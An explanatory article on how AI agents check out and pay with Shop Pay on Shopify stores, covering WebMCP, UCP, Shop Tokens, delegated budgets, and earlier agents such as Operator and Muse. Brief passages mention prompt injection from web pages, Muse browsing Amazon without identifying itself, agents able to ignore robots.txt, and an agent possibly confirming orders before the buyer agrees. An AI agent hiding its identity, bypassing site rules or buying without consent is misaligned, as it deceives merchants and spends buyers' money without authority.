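# Paying with Shop Pay through an AI agent on Shopify stores

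## What Shop Pay is and how an AI agent can reach a checkout

Shop Pay is the digital wallet of Shopify, a Canadian company whose software runs online stores for millions of merchants. On 28 September 2026, Shopify opened those stores' checkout pages, including Shop Pay, to AI agents that work inside a buyer's web browser. These agents could already search a store and fill a cart. They can now also read the checkout, change the delivery address or shipping option, apply a discount code and place the order once the buyer agrees (McSaveney, 2026, *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on*). Amazon, by contrast, forbids purchases on its site by agents it has not authorised (Loupia, 2026, *Shopify ouvre son checkout aux agents IA dans le navigateur*).

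### An ordinary checkout and the parties to it

After the cart, the buyer goes to the checkout and enters an email address or phone number, then a delivery address, and picks a shipping option or collection from a shop. There is also a box for discount codes. The buyer then chooses a way to pay, checks the total with shipping and tax, and presses a button usually labelled "Pay now", which leads to a receipt page. Some stores put all the steps before the receipt on one page, and others spread them over three.

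The page is harder to operate than it looks because its fields depend on one another. Ilya Grigorik, an engineer at Shopify, points out that the available payment methods vary with the cart, the buyer and the market, and that discounts have their own rules about which can be combined. A new delivery address can therefore change the shipping price, the tax, the total and the list of payment methods.

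A Shop Pay purchase involves several businesses. Suppose the buyer orders a $60 kettle and pays by card. The store is normally the merchant of record, the business that legally makes the sale and is responsible for refunds and disputes. The wallet stores the card details and supplies them so the buyer doesn't have to type them in. A payment processor then sends a request for $60 through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card. Shopify has its own processing service, Shopify Payments, which handled 65% of the value of sales on the platform in the third quarter of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify President*. The bank approves or declines the request within seconds, and the merchant receives the money later, minus fees. If the kettle never arrives and the merchant won't give a refund, the buyer can ask the bank for a chargeback, which reverses the charge.

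The buyer's bank may require a 3-D Secure check, in which the buyer proves their identity before the payment goes through, typically by approving the purchase in a banking app or entering a one-time code. European banks do this often because EU law requires strong authentication for many online payments. The request goes to the buyer's phone, so an agent that has filled in everything else correctly may still have to wait for the buyer to respond.

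An agent that fills in a checkout in the buyer's browser operates the page for the buyer without becoming one of these parties. The same merchant sells the kettle, the same wallet supplies the card and the same bank approves the charge.

### Shop Pay as a buyer uses it

A person usually joins Shop Pay by ticking a box at a store's checkout to save their details. Shopify then stores their cards, addresses, email address and phone number. When the buyer later checks out at a store that accepts Shop Pay, even one they have never visited, they enter that email address or phone number. Shopify matches it to the account and sends a one-time code. After the buyer enters the code, the saved address and card appear in the checkout, and the buyer only has to press Pay now. In a browser where the buyer has logged in before, Shopify can often skip the code.

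An agent can't open the wallet with an email address alone, because the login code goes to the buyer's phone or inbox. An agent that can read the inbox could get the code itself. In a browser where the buyer has already logged in, the agent can select a saved card without a new code, which explains much of the interest in browser agents.

Shopify says Shop Pay's network has more than 250 million shoppers, The Paypers reported when the company announced its spring 2026 product update. That count may well include people who used the wallet once and never came back, so payment volume is a better gauge of use. Digital Transactions News' *AI Takes the Stage in Shopify's Latest POS Platform Update* (2026) reported a volume of $35 billion for the first quarter of 2026, up 59% from a year earlier. This is gross merchandise volume, which Rijo (2026), in *Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred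 orders rise 3.3x*, defines as the total value of orders, net of refunds and including shipping, duties and value-added tax. Shopify's own revenue is a small fraction of this volume.

Shop Pay handled about $29 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to PYMNTS, a little under a third of the $92 billion in sales that Rijo gives for the whole Shopify platform. The share has probably risen since, because Shop Pay grew 59% in the first quarter of 2026 while sales on the platform grew 35%. By the third quarter of 2026, the platform's total had reached $119.1 billion.

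Shop Pay is also available outside Shopify's own stores. In 2021 Shopify offered it to outside merchants who sold on Facebook, Instagram and Google. Other merchants could later add it to their own websites, though they had to go through Shopify's sales department and a fairly complex integration, according to Digital Transactions News. The spring 2026 update replaced this with a simpler sign-up for merchants on any platform. Buyers can now see the Shop Pay button in a checkout that Shopify did not build, but Shopify documents the new agent tools in its September release only for storefronts and checkout pages that run on its own software.

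### Three routes to a store

An agent does not have to use a browser. In Shopify's *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026), Yoav Weiss, who works on web standards at the company, divides the options into server-side calls, embedding and co-browsing.

In a server-side purchase, the agent's server sends requests to the merchant's server, and the agent never opens the store's pages. Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting AI models to outside tools. Shopify's MCP service for this is called Checkout MCP. According to Shopify, the agent adjusts the items and checks estimated totals in a cart, then creates a checkout from it when the buyer is ready to buy. If the merchant wants the buyer to review something, the agent receives a link to open in the buyer's browser. The buyer's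 browser login is not used before then, so an agent on this route needs a separate credential, the Shop Token, to charge a Shop Pay wallet.

Embedding shows the merchant's real checkout inside the agent's own interface, such as a panel in a chat app, so the buyer doesn't have to leave the conversation. Under the Embedded Checkout Protocol, which grew out of a Shopify product for showing checkouts inside apps, the merchant's page sends updates on the state of the order while the panel is open, and the agent's app sends back credentials and context. The app can supply an address it already has, or show the phone's own payment sheet instead of the card form.

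In co-browsing, the agent works alongside the buyer in a real browser session on the store's website. The browser may run on the buyer's computer or in the cloud, and the agent may do most of the work in the background until it needs the buyer's attention. Weiss calls this route particularly important because merchants keep their visual identity and their direct relationship with the customer. Merchants are Shopify's paying customers, so the company has a commercial reason to favour a method that brings buyers to their pages. Buyers benefit because their logins, cart and saved payment methods are already in the browser.

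Co-browsing had a technical weakness, however, because an agent on a page built for people has to study screenshots or the page's code, work out what each box is for, and simulate clicks and typing. Weiss describes this method, called browser automation, as slow and expensive, and often slower than the buyer would be alone. He adds that some merchants must obtain the buyer's explicit consent before a sale can become final, and an agent that only clicks through a page has no agreed way of learning about this requirement.

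### WebMCP

WebMCP is a proposed web standard meant to save agents from guessing how a page works. A page registers a set of named tools with the browser, each with a description of its purpose and a specification of the data it takes and returns. The agent gets the list from the browser and calls the tool it needs. To find a kettle, it calls the store's search tool with the word "kettle" and gets back products, prices and availability as structured data, without having to find the search box. As with MCP, the agent calls tools, but in WebMCP they belong to the open page. According to Shopify's *Web MCP tools*, they act on the buyer's live session, in the tab the buyer is looking at, and the list changes as the buyer moves from the storefront to the checkout. The checkout has its own tools, mainly for reading the details, changing them and placing the order.

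Engineers at Google and Microsoft drafted the proposal in a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium, the main standards body for the web. In August 2026, Shopify said it was helping them shape the specification. It was then adding the first tools to its merchants' storefronts, and it added tools to checkout a month later. The standard is still unsettled. Chrome 153 accepts a tool's inputs only as text strings, and Google plans to allow the more natural form from version 155.

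Support for the tools is also limited to browsers built on Chromium, the open-source code beneath Chrome and Microsoft's Edge. PayPal's *WebMCP is here* (2026), published twelve days before the checkout release, reported that OpenAI had recently built support into the browser inside its ChatGPT desktop app. According to the shares McSaveney charted, Chromium-based browsers had about 70% of the New Zealand market in September 2026 and Apple's Safari had 24%. The Chromium share is an upper limit on the method's reach, since the buyer also needs an agent that can call the tools.

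Web Bot Auth lets a store verify which operator's agent is sending a request. The agent's browser signs its requests with the operator's secret cryptographic key, and the website checks the signature with a matching public key that the operator publishes. Shopify instructs developers to sign their agents' browser requests this way. The signature identifies the software, but it does not unlock anything in the wallet or replace 3-D Secure, which identifies the person paying. The WebMCP tools take no login credentials from the agent, and what each tool can do depends on the buyer's page, session and checkout.

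### The Universal Commerce Protocol

WebMCP defines how an agent calls tools on any web page, but it has no specific terms for checkout details such as delivery options or discounts. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard that Shopify and Google developed together and released in January 2026, adds these terms. It sets a common format for a checkout's items, totals, messages and status, and merchants can add extensions for things like delivery. Shopify says agents can use UCP to handle loyalty credentials, subscription billing and the buyer's acceptance of final-sale terms, among other things. Etsy, Target, Walmart and Wayfair backed the protocol early, and The Keyword later listed Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Stripe as supporters.

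The merchant and the agent each publish a profile of what they can do, and a purchase uses the capabilities they share. In the example on Shopify's *Universal Commerce Protocol* page, the agent supports checkout and delivery choices, the merchant supports those and discounts, and both support Google Pay and Shop Pay. The agent could arrange delivery and pay with either wallet, but it could not enter a discount code. Each payment provider publishes instructions for its own method, the merchant lists the methods it will accept for the buyer's cart, and the buyer chooses among those the agent can also handle.

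UCP works over several kinds of connection, so it can be used with WebMCP. When an agent calls one of Shopify's WebMCP checkout tools, the tool returns a UCP checkout, whose status shows how far the purchase has got. "Incomplete" means information is missing and the agent should try to supply it. "Ready for complete" means the agent can finalise the order, although on Shopify's checkout pages it still needs the buyer's confirmation first. "Requires escalation" means the merchant needs something from the buyer. If the agent cannot resolve this itself, it gives the buyer a link to continue from where it stopped. Grigorik says the reasons for such a handoff include regulation, merchant policy and gaps in an agent's abilities. He expects agents to take over some of these steps as they improve, but thinks others will always need a person.

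## How agents paid before: form-filling, stored passwords and handoffs, 2025 to September 2026

Before Shopify's release of 28 September 2026, an agent in a buyer's browser had no tools to call at a Shopify checkout, so it had to use the page as it would on any other shop's site. Payment was the hard part, because it required a card number or a login, which buyers have good reason to keep from an AI model, and because many stores were trying to keep automated visitors out. From January 2025 onwards, some AI companies' agents filled in the form and returned control to the buyer for the card, while others used a card or password that the buyer had given them. OpenAI moved payment into its chatbot for a while, then switched to linking to the merchant's own checkout.

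### Filling in the form and leaving the card to the buyer

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use a web browser, to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. The browser ran on OpenAI's servers, and the user could take it over at any point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator and Computer-Using Agent bring autonomous AI agents closer to reality*, Operator took a screenshot, and the model chose the next step based on the image and what it had already done. Operator then clicked, scrolled or typed, and repeated the process with a new screenshot until the task was complete or it needed the user.

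At the checkout, an agent buying the $60 kettle takes a screenshot, and the model finds the email box in it. The agent clicks the box, types the buyer's email address and takes a second screenshot to check that the text went in. It does the same for the name, street and postcode. Entering the postcode may change the totals and move the button the agent was about to press, so the agent has to look again before its next click. Agents that read the page's code find the boxes more easily, but they also have to reread the page after each change.

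A store doesn't have to do anything for an agent to fill in its checkout forms. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), a model that can use ordinary buttons, menus and text fields can act on the web without a custom connection to each site. But each step needs another run of a large AI model, and a checkout has a lot of fields. Keegan wrote in *OpenAI’s “Operator” is here to slowly take over your computer* that Operator worked "very, very slowly", and Shopify later found in its own test that this method was slower and less reliable than structured tools.

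OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from software. The buyer typed the card number into the remote browser and gave control back. OpenAI said Operator should then ask for approval before submitting the order. The software developer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI's staff used "take control" in their demonstration to enter a card for the final purchase.

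Outside a takeover, the agent could see whatever was on the page, including the buyer's name, address and order. OpenAI said that Operator did not collect or take screenshots of what the user typed during a takeover, but buyers could not check this because the browser ran on OpenAI's machines. A store login could last beyond the purchase, which is presumably why OpenAI gave users a button that logged them out of every site at once. If the store had a card on file, an agent that was still logged in might have reached the payment step without needing the card number.

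The takeover protected the card number, but it required the buyer to be there. If the buyer had left, the cart could go unpaid. Keegan reports that Operator made a consequential mistake 13% of the time in early testing, for example by emailing the wrong person. That figure covers several kinds of tasks, so it isn't a failure rate for checkouts, though sending an order to the wrong address would be a similar mistake. Web pages could also contain text written to mislead the agent, which is called prompt injection. OpenAI used a second model to monitor for suspicious behaviour and pause the task.

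OpenAI later moved Operator to a newer model, o3. According to OpenAI's *o3 CUA System Card*, the new version still asked for confirmation before finalising a transaction and still refused the riskiest tasks. In July 2025 the company merged Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent. The request for approval came from OpenAI's system, and a store receiving the order could not tell from the clicks whether the agent had asked anyone.

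### Giving the agent a card or a password

A buyer who doesn't want to sit by the screen can give the agent credentials beforehand. The crudest way is to type a card number into the chat, which exposes it to the model and leaves it in the conversation history. Meta took a more careful approach with Muse, a personal agent it launched in the United States on 8 September 2026. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The machine also stores the user's credentials, and Meta says that no other user's agent can reach it.

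PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* describes how Meta's agent, Muse, pays. The buyer saves a card or a login, and Muse opens the store in its own browser. Before paying, it asks the buyer to choose Allow or Deny. If the buyer allows the purchase, Muse completes it using the details from secure storage. Meta says Muse can do this without seeing passwords or payment methods, and that a separate program called Sentinel must approve everything the agent sends to the internet. Muse browses without asking and stops for approval only before steps that are hard to undo, because Meta's designers reasoned that people who get a prompt at every step learn to approve everything.

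Part of this account comes from Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected the app's code and published his findings about three hours after Meta's announcement. He found a browser mode that types card details into whatever form the merchant presents, and separate modes for Shopify stores and for sites that use the payments company Stripe. A buyer can also decline all of these and go to the merchant's website. The code shows what Muse can do, but not how often its purchases go through.

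A single-use virtual card limits the damage if someone steals the number. Muse can pay with Link, Stripe's wallet, which generates a new card number for each transaction, so the merchant never gets the real one. Meta advertised free cover through Link for lost or damaged items, price drops and returns. PPC Land checked Link's help page and found the limits listed in pounds, up to £1,000 for a refund guarantee, although Muse was available only in the United States. It is therefore unclear what an American buyer could claim.

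Giving an agent a store password exposes more than giving it a card number. Once logged in, the agent can use the saved cards and open the order history and address book. To the store, the login looks like the customer's own.

Whichever credential an agent has, it still has to get through a page built for people, and stores have spent years learning to stop software from doing that. Brent W. Peterson, who writes about agentic commerce, commented under Kaziukėnas's post that an agent typing card details "looks like the spam bots they have been fighting for years". Automated clients were making 53% of web requests by July 2026, according to PPC Land, so merchants had plenty of unwanted traffic to filter. Kaziukėnas expected most site operators to block browsing agents outright.

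Some merchants blocked agents by accident. Walmart was a Muse partner and wanted the orders, but its site turned agents away at a human-verification button, according to a TechCrunch report that McSaveney cites. Walmart said this was unintentional. Shopify put warnings in its merchants' robots.txt files rather than block agents generally. These files set out what automated visitors may do, and Shopify required agents that buy on people's behalf to include a human review. However, a robots.txt file can't enforce its rules, so an agent's developer can ignore them.

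### Paying inside ChatGPT

On 29 September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which was meant to let ChatGPT users in the United States buy products without visiting the merchant's web page. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT* that the service began with Etsy sellers and that OpenAI promised to add more than a million Shopify merchants "soon".

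A user might ask for hiking boots under $150 and get a list of suggestions. Those from merchants that had joined the scheme came with a Buy button. The user clicked it and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details without leaving the chat. Subscribers could pay with the card on file for their ChatGPT subscription or save another one. ChatGPT and the merchant exchanged the order as structured data, so ChatGPT didn't have to find the fields in a web form.

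OpenAI and Stripe had developed an open standard for this, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which puts the payment details into an encrypted token. In Stripe's version, the token works only for a particular merchant, up to a maximum amount and for a limited time. The merchant remains the seller and uses the token to charge the card through a payment processor. A thief who intercepted the token for a $60 kettle could not spend it at another store, which makes this safer than typing a card number into a form.

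Merchants paid OpenAI a small fee on each purchase. OpenAI said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT recommended. When several merchants sold the same product, though, having Instant Checkout was a factor in which of them ChatGPT showed. That gave merchants a reason to join, but they had to connect their systems before the button could appear.

Instant Checkout lasted less than six months in its original form. In early March 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was scaling it back. On 11 March, Shopify seemed to contradict that report when it told merchants by email that buyers would soon be able to "complete purchases inside ChatGPT". OpenAI then explained that the phrase referred to finding products, and that buyers would not pay through Instant Checkout, according to Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026).

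OpenAI told Modern Retail that it was prioritizing search and product discovery, and that Instant Checkout was moving to apps, the programs that other companies build to run inside ChatGPT. It did not explain what was wrong with the old plan. Modern Retail adds that it remained unclear how many shoppers were comfortable paying in a chat window, and OpenAI gave no sales figures in its statement. The work of connecting merchants may also have contributed to the change, since a checkout inside a chatbot has to reproduce each store's rules. Under the later arrangement, the merchant's page handled those rules.

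Other companies continued to offer payment inside a chatbot. The Paypers reported that some brands had already begun selling through Google's AI Mode and Gemini app when Shopify opened its new ChatGPT channel later that month.

### A link to the merchant's own checkout

In September 2025 Shopify promised sales in ChatGPT with "no links or redirects", but by March 2026 it was telling Digital Commerce 360 that buyers would find products in ChatGPT and pay on the merchant's online store. The store opens in a browser inside the ChatGPT app on a phone and in a separate tab on a computer.

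Shopify stores accept links that list the items and quantities, and can also include a discount code and the buyer's contact details. Opening one brings up the checkout with those details filled in. An agent using Checkout MCP can get a similar link for a checkout it has already prepared. The kettle buyer then only has to pick a shipping option, log in to Shop Pay or enter a card, and press Pay now. For purchases that begin in ChatGPT, Shopify's statement covers where the buyer pays but not how much of the form is already filled in.

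Merchants keep their prices, payment methods and checkout customisations this way, The Paypers reports, and they remain the merchant of record. Orders appear in their Shopify records marked as coming from ChatGPT. Merchants pay only the usual processing charges, whereas OpenAI had taken a fee on each Instant Checkout sale. Shopify could therefore switch the channel on by default, without each merchant having to build a ChatGPT app.

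The link also keeps credentials away from the agent, which normally can't see the page once the buyer has opened it. But the buyer has to do the part of the job people most want to avoid. A browser inside an app often doesn't share logins with the phone's main browser, so the buyer may have to enter a new Shop Pay code. Some buyers will give up there, and the agent may never get confirmation of whether they bought the kettle.

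### Amazon's block of Muse

Meta's Muse agent shopped on Amazon's site without first reaching an agreement with Amazon. The app was downloaded more than 730,000 times in its first five days (Deutscher, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*, 2026). Amazon asked Meta to exclude its store from Muse, and Meta declined (TechSpot, *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*, 2026; MediaPost, *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent*, 2026).

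Amazon then blocked Muse. Bishop (2026) broke the news in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* late on 20 September, Seattle time. People who tried to use Muse on Amazon got the notice "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use".

According to Bishop's report, as quoted by Gruber (2026) in *Amazon Blocks Meta’s Muse AI Assistant*, Amazon complained that Meta had not told it Muse would access its store, that the agent did not identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Deutscher adds that Amazon objected that Muse could open a customer's account pages and purchase history when the customer asked it to.

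Meta could have dealt with the complaint about identification quite easily by including the short piece of text that Amazon's terms require in an agent's requests to the site. Other software can copy this text, so it proves less than a Web Bot Auth signature, but it lets Amazon recognize the agent. It also makes the agent easier to block, which may be why Muse's requests left it out.

Neither Deutscher nor TechSpot quotes a reply from Meta. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Shopping Bot, So Zuckerberg Cut A Deal* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that within days Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a list of retail partners that did not include Amazon. The announcement did not answer the complaints.

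Meta said at the launch that Muse could not see passwords or payment methods. TechSpot finds this partly at odds with Amazon's complaint, but the two can both be true. Meta was referring to the AI model, which uses a password without seeing it, while Amazon objected to a third party storing the password at all, which Meta's cloud does. Deutscher reports that Meta could in theory still access the data on users' machines, and that it was testing a version, due later in 2026, that would make this impossible. Amazon therefore had grounds for its concern about storage, though it did not show that Meta had misused anything.

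Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, is torn about the block. He thinks it's normal for Amazon to cut off software it never authorised. But if he told a human assistant to buy something on Amazon, the assistant would do it, and Amazon couldn't stop them. He supposes Amazon would answer that it won't let Meta's software crawl its store and collect purchase data. The difference in scale supports that answer, because a human assistant learns one employer's shopping habits, while Meta could learn those of everyone who uses Muse.

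Amazon also had commercial reasons. It earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, and an agent that goes straight to a product makes little use of sponsored listings. Amazon itself had not always asked permission either. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes the case of Sarah Burzio, a stationery seller who did not sell on Amazon. Around Christmas 2025, she noticed a flurry of orders from anonymous Amazon email addresses. An experimental AI tool had copied her listings, and Amazon was buying from her on its customers' behalf. She welcomed the sales until people started complaining.

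In 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes a shopping agent, but an appeals court ruled against Amazon in August 2026. Deutscher notes that the decision did not stop Amazon from blocking agents that break its terms, so it could still shut Muse out by technical means. Albu (2026), in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*, contrasts Amazon's block with Shopify's agreement to let Muse users pay with Shop Pay on its merchants' stores.

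### The four methods compared

| Method | Who holds the credentials | Who presses the final button | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser automation with a takeover, as in Operator | The buyer, who types in the card or login | The agent after the buyer approves, or the buyer during a takeover | The agent misreads the page, or the buyer is away when it needs them |
| Card or password given to the agent, as in Muse | The agent company's cloud storage, or a wallet that issues single-use cards | The agent, after the buyer chooses Allow | The store blocks the agent, or a stored login exposes the whole account |
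| Payment inside a chatbot, as in Instant Checkout | The chatbot company and its payment provider; the merchant gets a token | The buyer, in the chat | The merchant has not connected its systems |
| Link to the merchant's checkout | The buyer, their wallet or the store | The buyer, on the merchant's page | The buyer has to finish the checkout and may give up |

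## Shop Pay credentials for agents that work through servers, January to September 2026

An agent that buys through Checkout MCP can't use the buyer's browser login, so it pays from the Shop Pay wallet with a Shop Token. The buyer doesn't have to give the agent a card number or store password, and sometimes doesn't have to approve the purchase. Shopify documented the whole process but did not let most agents carry out the last step.

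The first version, Shopify's *Shop Pay Payment Instrument* (2026), is a data format dated 23 January 2026, the month UCP was released. It has fields for a monthly spending limit and the amount left. The file also refers to an April version of UCP, so Shopify must have edited it after that date and may have added these fields then. A fuller version is dated 25 August.

### From the checkout to the charge

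In UCP, a payment handler is a set of instructions that a payment provider publishes. Under UCP's *Payment Handler Specification Guide*, the merchant advertises the handler, the platform (the company that runs the agent) obtains something to pay with, and the merchant processes it.

Suppose an agent is buying the $60 kettle. Its server calls the create_checkout tool with the kettle and the buyer's email address, and gets back a checkout with a status, the totals so far and a link to the same checkout on the merchant's site. The agent then calls update_checkout to add the delivery address, and the new totals include shipping and tax. According to Shopify's *Checkout MCP*, each update replaces the whole checkout, so an agent that sends a new address but leaves out the buyer's details deletes those details.

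The response also lists the payment methods the merchant will accept for this order. Shopify adds Shop Pay automatically for eligible checkouts at its own merchants' stores, while outside merchants have to register first. According to Shopify's *Shop Pay payment handler specification*, an agent can't rely on the store's public profile to tell whether Shop Pay is available, because that depends on the buyer's country, the currency, the cart and the merchant's settings. The agent has to check the list again whenever the items, address, shipping option or total change. If Shop Pay is no longer on the list when the agent pays, the merchant can't accept the token.

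If Shop Pay is still available, the platform obtains a Shop Token and submits it by calling complete_checkout. The merchant checks that the payment matches a Shop Pay handler it has set up, redeems the token with Shop Pay and returns a completed checkout with an order number. Each attempt carries a unique key. If the connection drops and the agent retries with the same key, the merchant returns the first result without charging the buyer again.

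Buyers can pay with a saved card, Shop Cash (a balance in their Shop account) or an instalment plan. They can also use Shop Cash for part of an order and a card for the rest. When a buyer has linked an account, the platform can see the card's brand, last four digits, expiry date and issuing bank, plus any nickname the buyer gave it. Shopify promises buyers on its help page *Using Shop with personal AI agents* that an agent can't access payment details such as credit card information. Going by the specification, that is true of the full card number but not of the card details listed above.

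A platform can also use the buyer's wallet at a merchant that doesn't accept Shop Pay through UCP. Shop Pay then creates another kind of payment credential from the wallet, and the merchant runs it through its own payment processor.

### Confirming one order in the Shop Pay Element

One way for a platform to get a Shop Token is to embed the Shop Pay Element in its own checkout page. The buyer reviews and confirms the purchase in the wallet, and the Element returns a token to the platform. If the buyer is ordering from three stores at once, the platform gets three tokens, one for each checkout.

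Each token expires after a limited time and works only once. Before the merchant charges the wallet, Shop Pay checks that the buyer's confirmation covers the checkout's ID, currency, destination, total and payment instrument, and refuses the payment if it doesn't. If the buyer confirmed the kettle at $68, including tax and delivery to their home, the agent couldn't use that token to send the kettle to another address, or to pay $75 after switching to express delivery. It would have to ask the buyer to confirm again.

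This is stricter than the Stripe token behind ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, which fixed the merchant and a maximum amount. But Shopify doesn't mention the items in its list of five checks, so these checks alone may not catch a swap for another product at the same price.

The Element also gives the platform little access to the buyer's account. The credential that loads it identifies only the platform's application, not the buyer, and doesn't allow the platform to act on the buyer's behalf elsewhere. But the buyer has to be there to confirm every purchase, so the Element is poorly suited to someone who wants an agent to reorder coffee while they are at work.

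### Linking an account once

Buyers who want an agent to keep its access between purchases can use identity linking instead. UCP describes it as a way to move from access as an agent to access as a particular user. The buyer signs in to Shop and approves a set of permissions through OAuth, a common standard that lets one service use an account at another without learning its password. According to Shopify's instructions for developers, the platform then exchanges an access token from Shop for tokens that identify the buyer to Shopify and its merchants' stores.

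If the permissions cover the wallet, a merchant's checkout response includes the buyer's address information and saved payment instruments. To pay for the kettle, the platform submits the ID of one of these instruments, and the merchant looks up the credential on its server. The platform can use the same wallet token for later orders at other stores. The accompanying access token expires, so the buyer may occasionally have to sign in again.

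The reusable wallet token carries more risk than a token from the Element. Someone who steals an Element token can at most pay for the order the buyer confirmed, whereas a linked wallet can pay for orders the buyer has never seen. Shopify limits this risk by tying the wallet token to one buyer and one platform, and by requiring a current access token alongside it. The buyer authorizes spending separately, by approving either a single purchase or a budget.

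### Payment approvals and delegated budgets

A payment approval lets a platform with a linked account ask the buyer for permission at the time of purchase. After the buyer approves the purchase through Shop Pay, the platform adds the approval's ID to its request to complete the checkout. The merchant includes that ID when it takes the payment. The buyer has to respond to the approval request but doesn't have to go through the store's checkout page.

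A delegated budget lets the agent pay, up to a limit, without asking the buyer to approve each payment. It is off by default, and the agent normally prepares a checkout and gives the buyer a link to pay. To enable it, the buyer opens the connection settings in the Shop app, chooses the agent, turns on "Allow agent to pay for me" and sets an amount. The same screen shows how much is left, and the buyer can withdraw the permission there at any time.

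Shopify's specification has an example of a saved card with a budget. The limit is 80272 and the remaining amount is 40136, both in the minor units of the checkout's currency. In US dollars, the buyer has allowed $802.72 for the month and the agent has $401.36 left. If the agent then orders a coffee machine for $350, including shipping and tax, it can pay without further approval and has $51.36 left. If it next tries to buy the $60 kettle, it is $8.64 short before shipping and tax, so it needs the buyer's approval. The remaining budget stays at $51.36 while the agent waits.

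In the January format, a monthly budget resets each calendar month. But the example in the August specification renews on 21 May, so the month may run from the day the buyer set the budget. The remaining amount in the January format is the balance when the agent looked it up, so an agent with two orders under way at once could be working from an outdated figure.

Shopify's help page lists weekly, monthly and total budgets that a buyer can set, but the specification supports only budgets that renew monthly. A weekly budget may work through some part of the system that the specification doesn't cover, or one of the two documents may be out of date.

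The budget limits the agent's total spending, but that spending may be spread across more than one card. According to the help page, a personal agent first tries the card last used in the Shop wallet, then other valid saved cards if the payment fails. A personal purchase could therefore end up on a work card saved in the wallet. Shopify also makes the buyer responsible for the agent's orders and warns that disputing one might fail. The agent accepts the store's return, refund and cancellation policies on the buyer's behalf. Shopify suggests telling the agent in advance not to buy from stores that don't accept returns.

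Even a purchase within the budget may need the buyer to act, because the bank can still require a 3-D Secure check. The merchant then marks the checkout as in progress and returns a link to the check, if both the merchant and the platform support this. Otherwise the buyer has to continue on the merchant's checkout page.

Shopify publishes the *Shop CLI Skill*, a file of instructions and commands that personal agents such as OpenClaw or Hermes can install. The instructions are not entirely consistent about asking permission. Shopify tells the agent to offer the user a budget so it can complete checkouts "without asking each time". Elsewhere, Shopify requires the agent to confirm the item, quantity, price, address, shipping method and total before every order, and to get the user's explicit permission even when there is a budget.

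Shopify probably wants agents to follow the stricter rule, since it appears in the section on checkout, but its enforcement depends largely on the agent. The command that places the order needs a confirmation flag, which the agent adds itself after talking to the user. An agent that misunderstood the conversation could add the flag too early. The spending limit is a firmer protection, because the buyer sets it in the Shop app, outside the conversation.

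In the file, Shopify also instructs the agent to find and suggest similar products if a buyer has a budget but the chosen store doesn't accept Shop's agent payments. A merchant that doesn't accept these payments may therefore lose a sale to one that does, even though the buyer had already picked a product and could have paid through an ordinary link.

### Who could complete a checkout

On 17 June 2026, Shopify announced in *Agentic commerce for every developer* (2026) that developers no longer needed approval to build on its agent tools. They could register a profile and build everything "from product search to checkout". But most developers could only create a checkout and couldn't place the order.

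Shopify's *Auth and rate limiting* divides agents by how they identify themselves. Anonymous agents can search products and build carts, and agents that sign their requests can also create and update checkouts. To complete a checkout, an agent needs an access token from Shopify with permission to make purchases. Most agents on general access don't have that permission, so they give the buyer a link to finish checkout on the merchant's page.

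An agent using an access token must also send the buyer's IP address, the number that identifies a device's internet connection, with each tool call to a store. Shopify says the call fails if no buyer is present, as when a scheduled job starts the purchase. A delegated budget lets the agent pay without the buyer's approval, but a platform still can't rely on a scheduled job to place repeat orders.

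CartAI, a company that provides checkout software for agents, ran into both restrictions in mid-2026. *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*, its thread on Shopify's developer forum, describes building the whole process and testing it on live stores. CartAI first got an error about a missing IP address and tried three ways of sending one before another forum user supplied the name of the field. The request then went through, but Shopify refused to complete the order because the checkout was ineligible for completion by API, that is, by a direct request from the agent's server. CartAI compared the public profiles of several merchants and found nothing in them that would have predicted the refusal.

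A longer thread, *How can a Token-tier UCP client obtain permission to call complete_checkout?*, helped explain the refusals. Peter_Amadon asked the question on behalf of Gratos, a gifting service whose buyers review and confirm each order. Gratos could create checkouts and advance them until they looked ready, but it couldn't complete them. Other developers added their own results. Manil Uppal tested an order at a live store for a $12.99 item, which came to $20.54 with shipping and tax. The checkout reached "ready for complete", but when Uppal submitted a card token, the status changed to "requires escalation" and Shopify returned the same refusal without charging the card.

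Uppal suspected that the agent and the merchant needed separate clearance, and a Shopify employee confirmed it. The agent's access token needs permission to complete checkouts, and the merchant must have that agent's sales channel enabled, which is possible only after Shopify has approved the agent. "Ready for complete" means that the order has all its details, such as an address and a total, not that the agent may place it.

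The employee checked internally and reported that Shopify granted the permission case by case, with no public application or waiting list. Another developer in Peter_Amadon's thread had already requested the permission from Shopify's login server, which denied access. The server rejected an invented permission as invalid, so the real one evidently existed and Shopify was withholding it.

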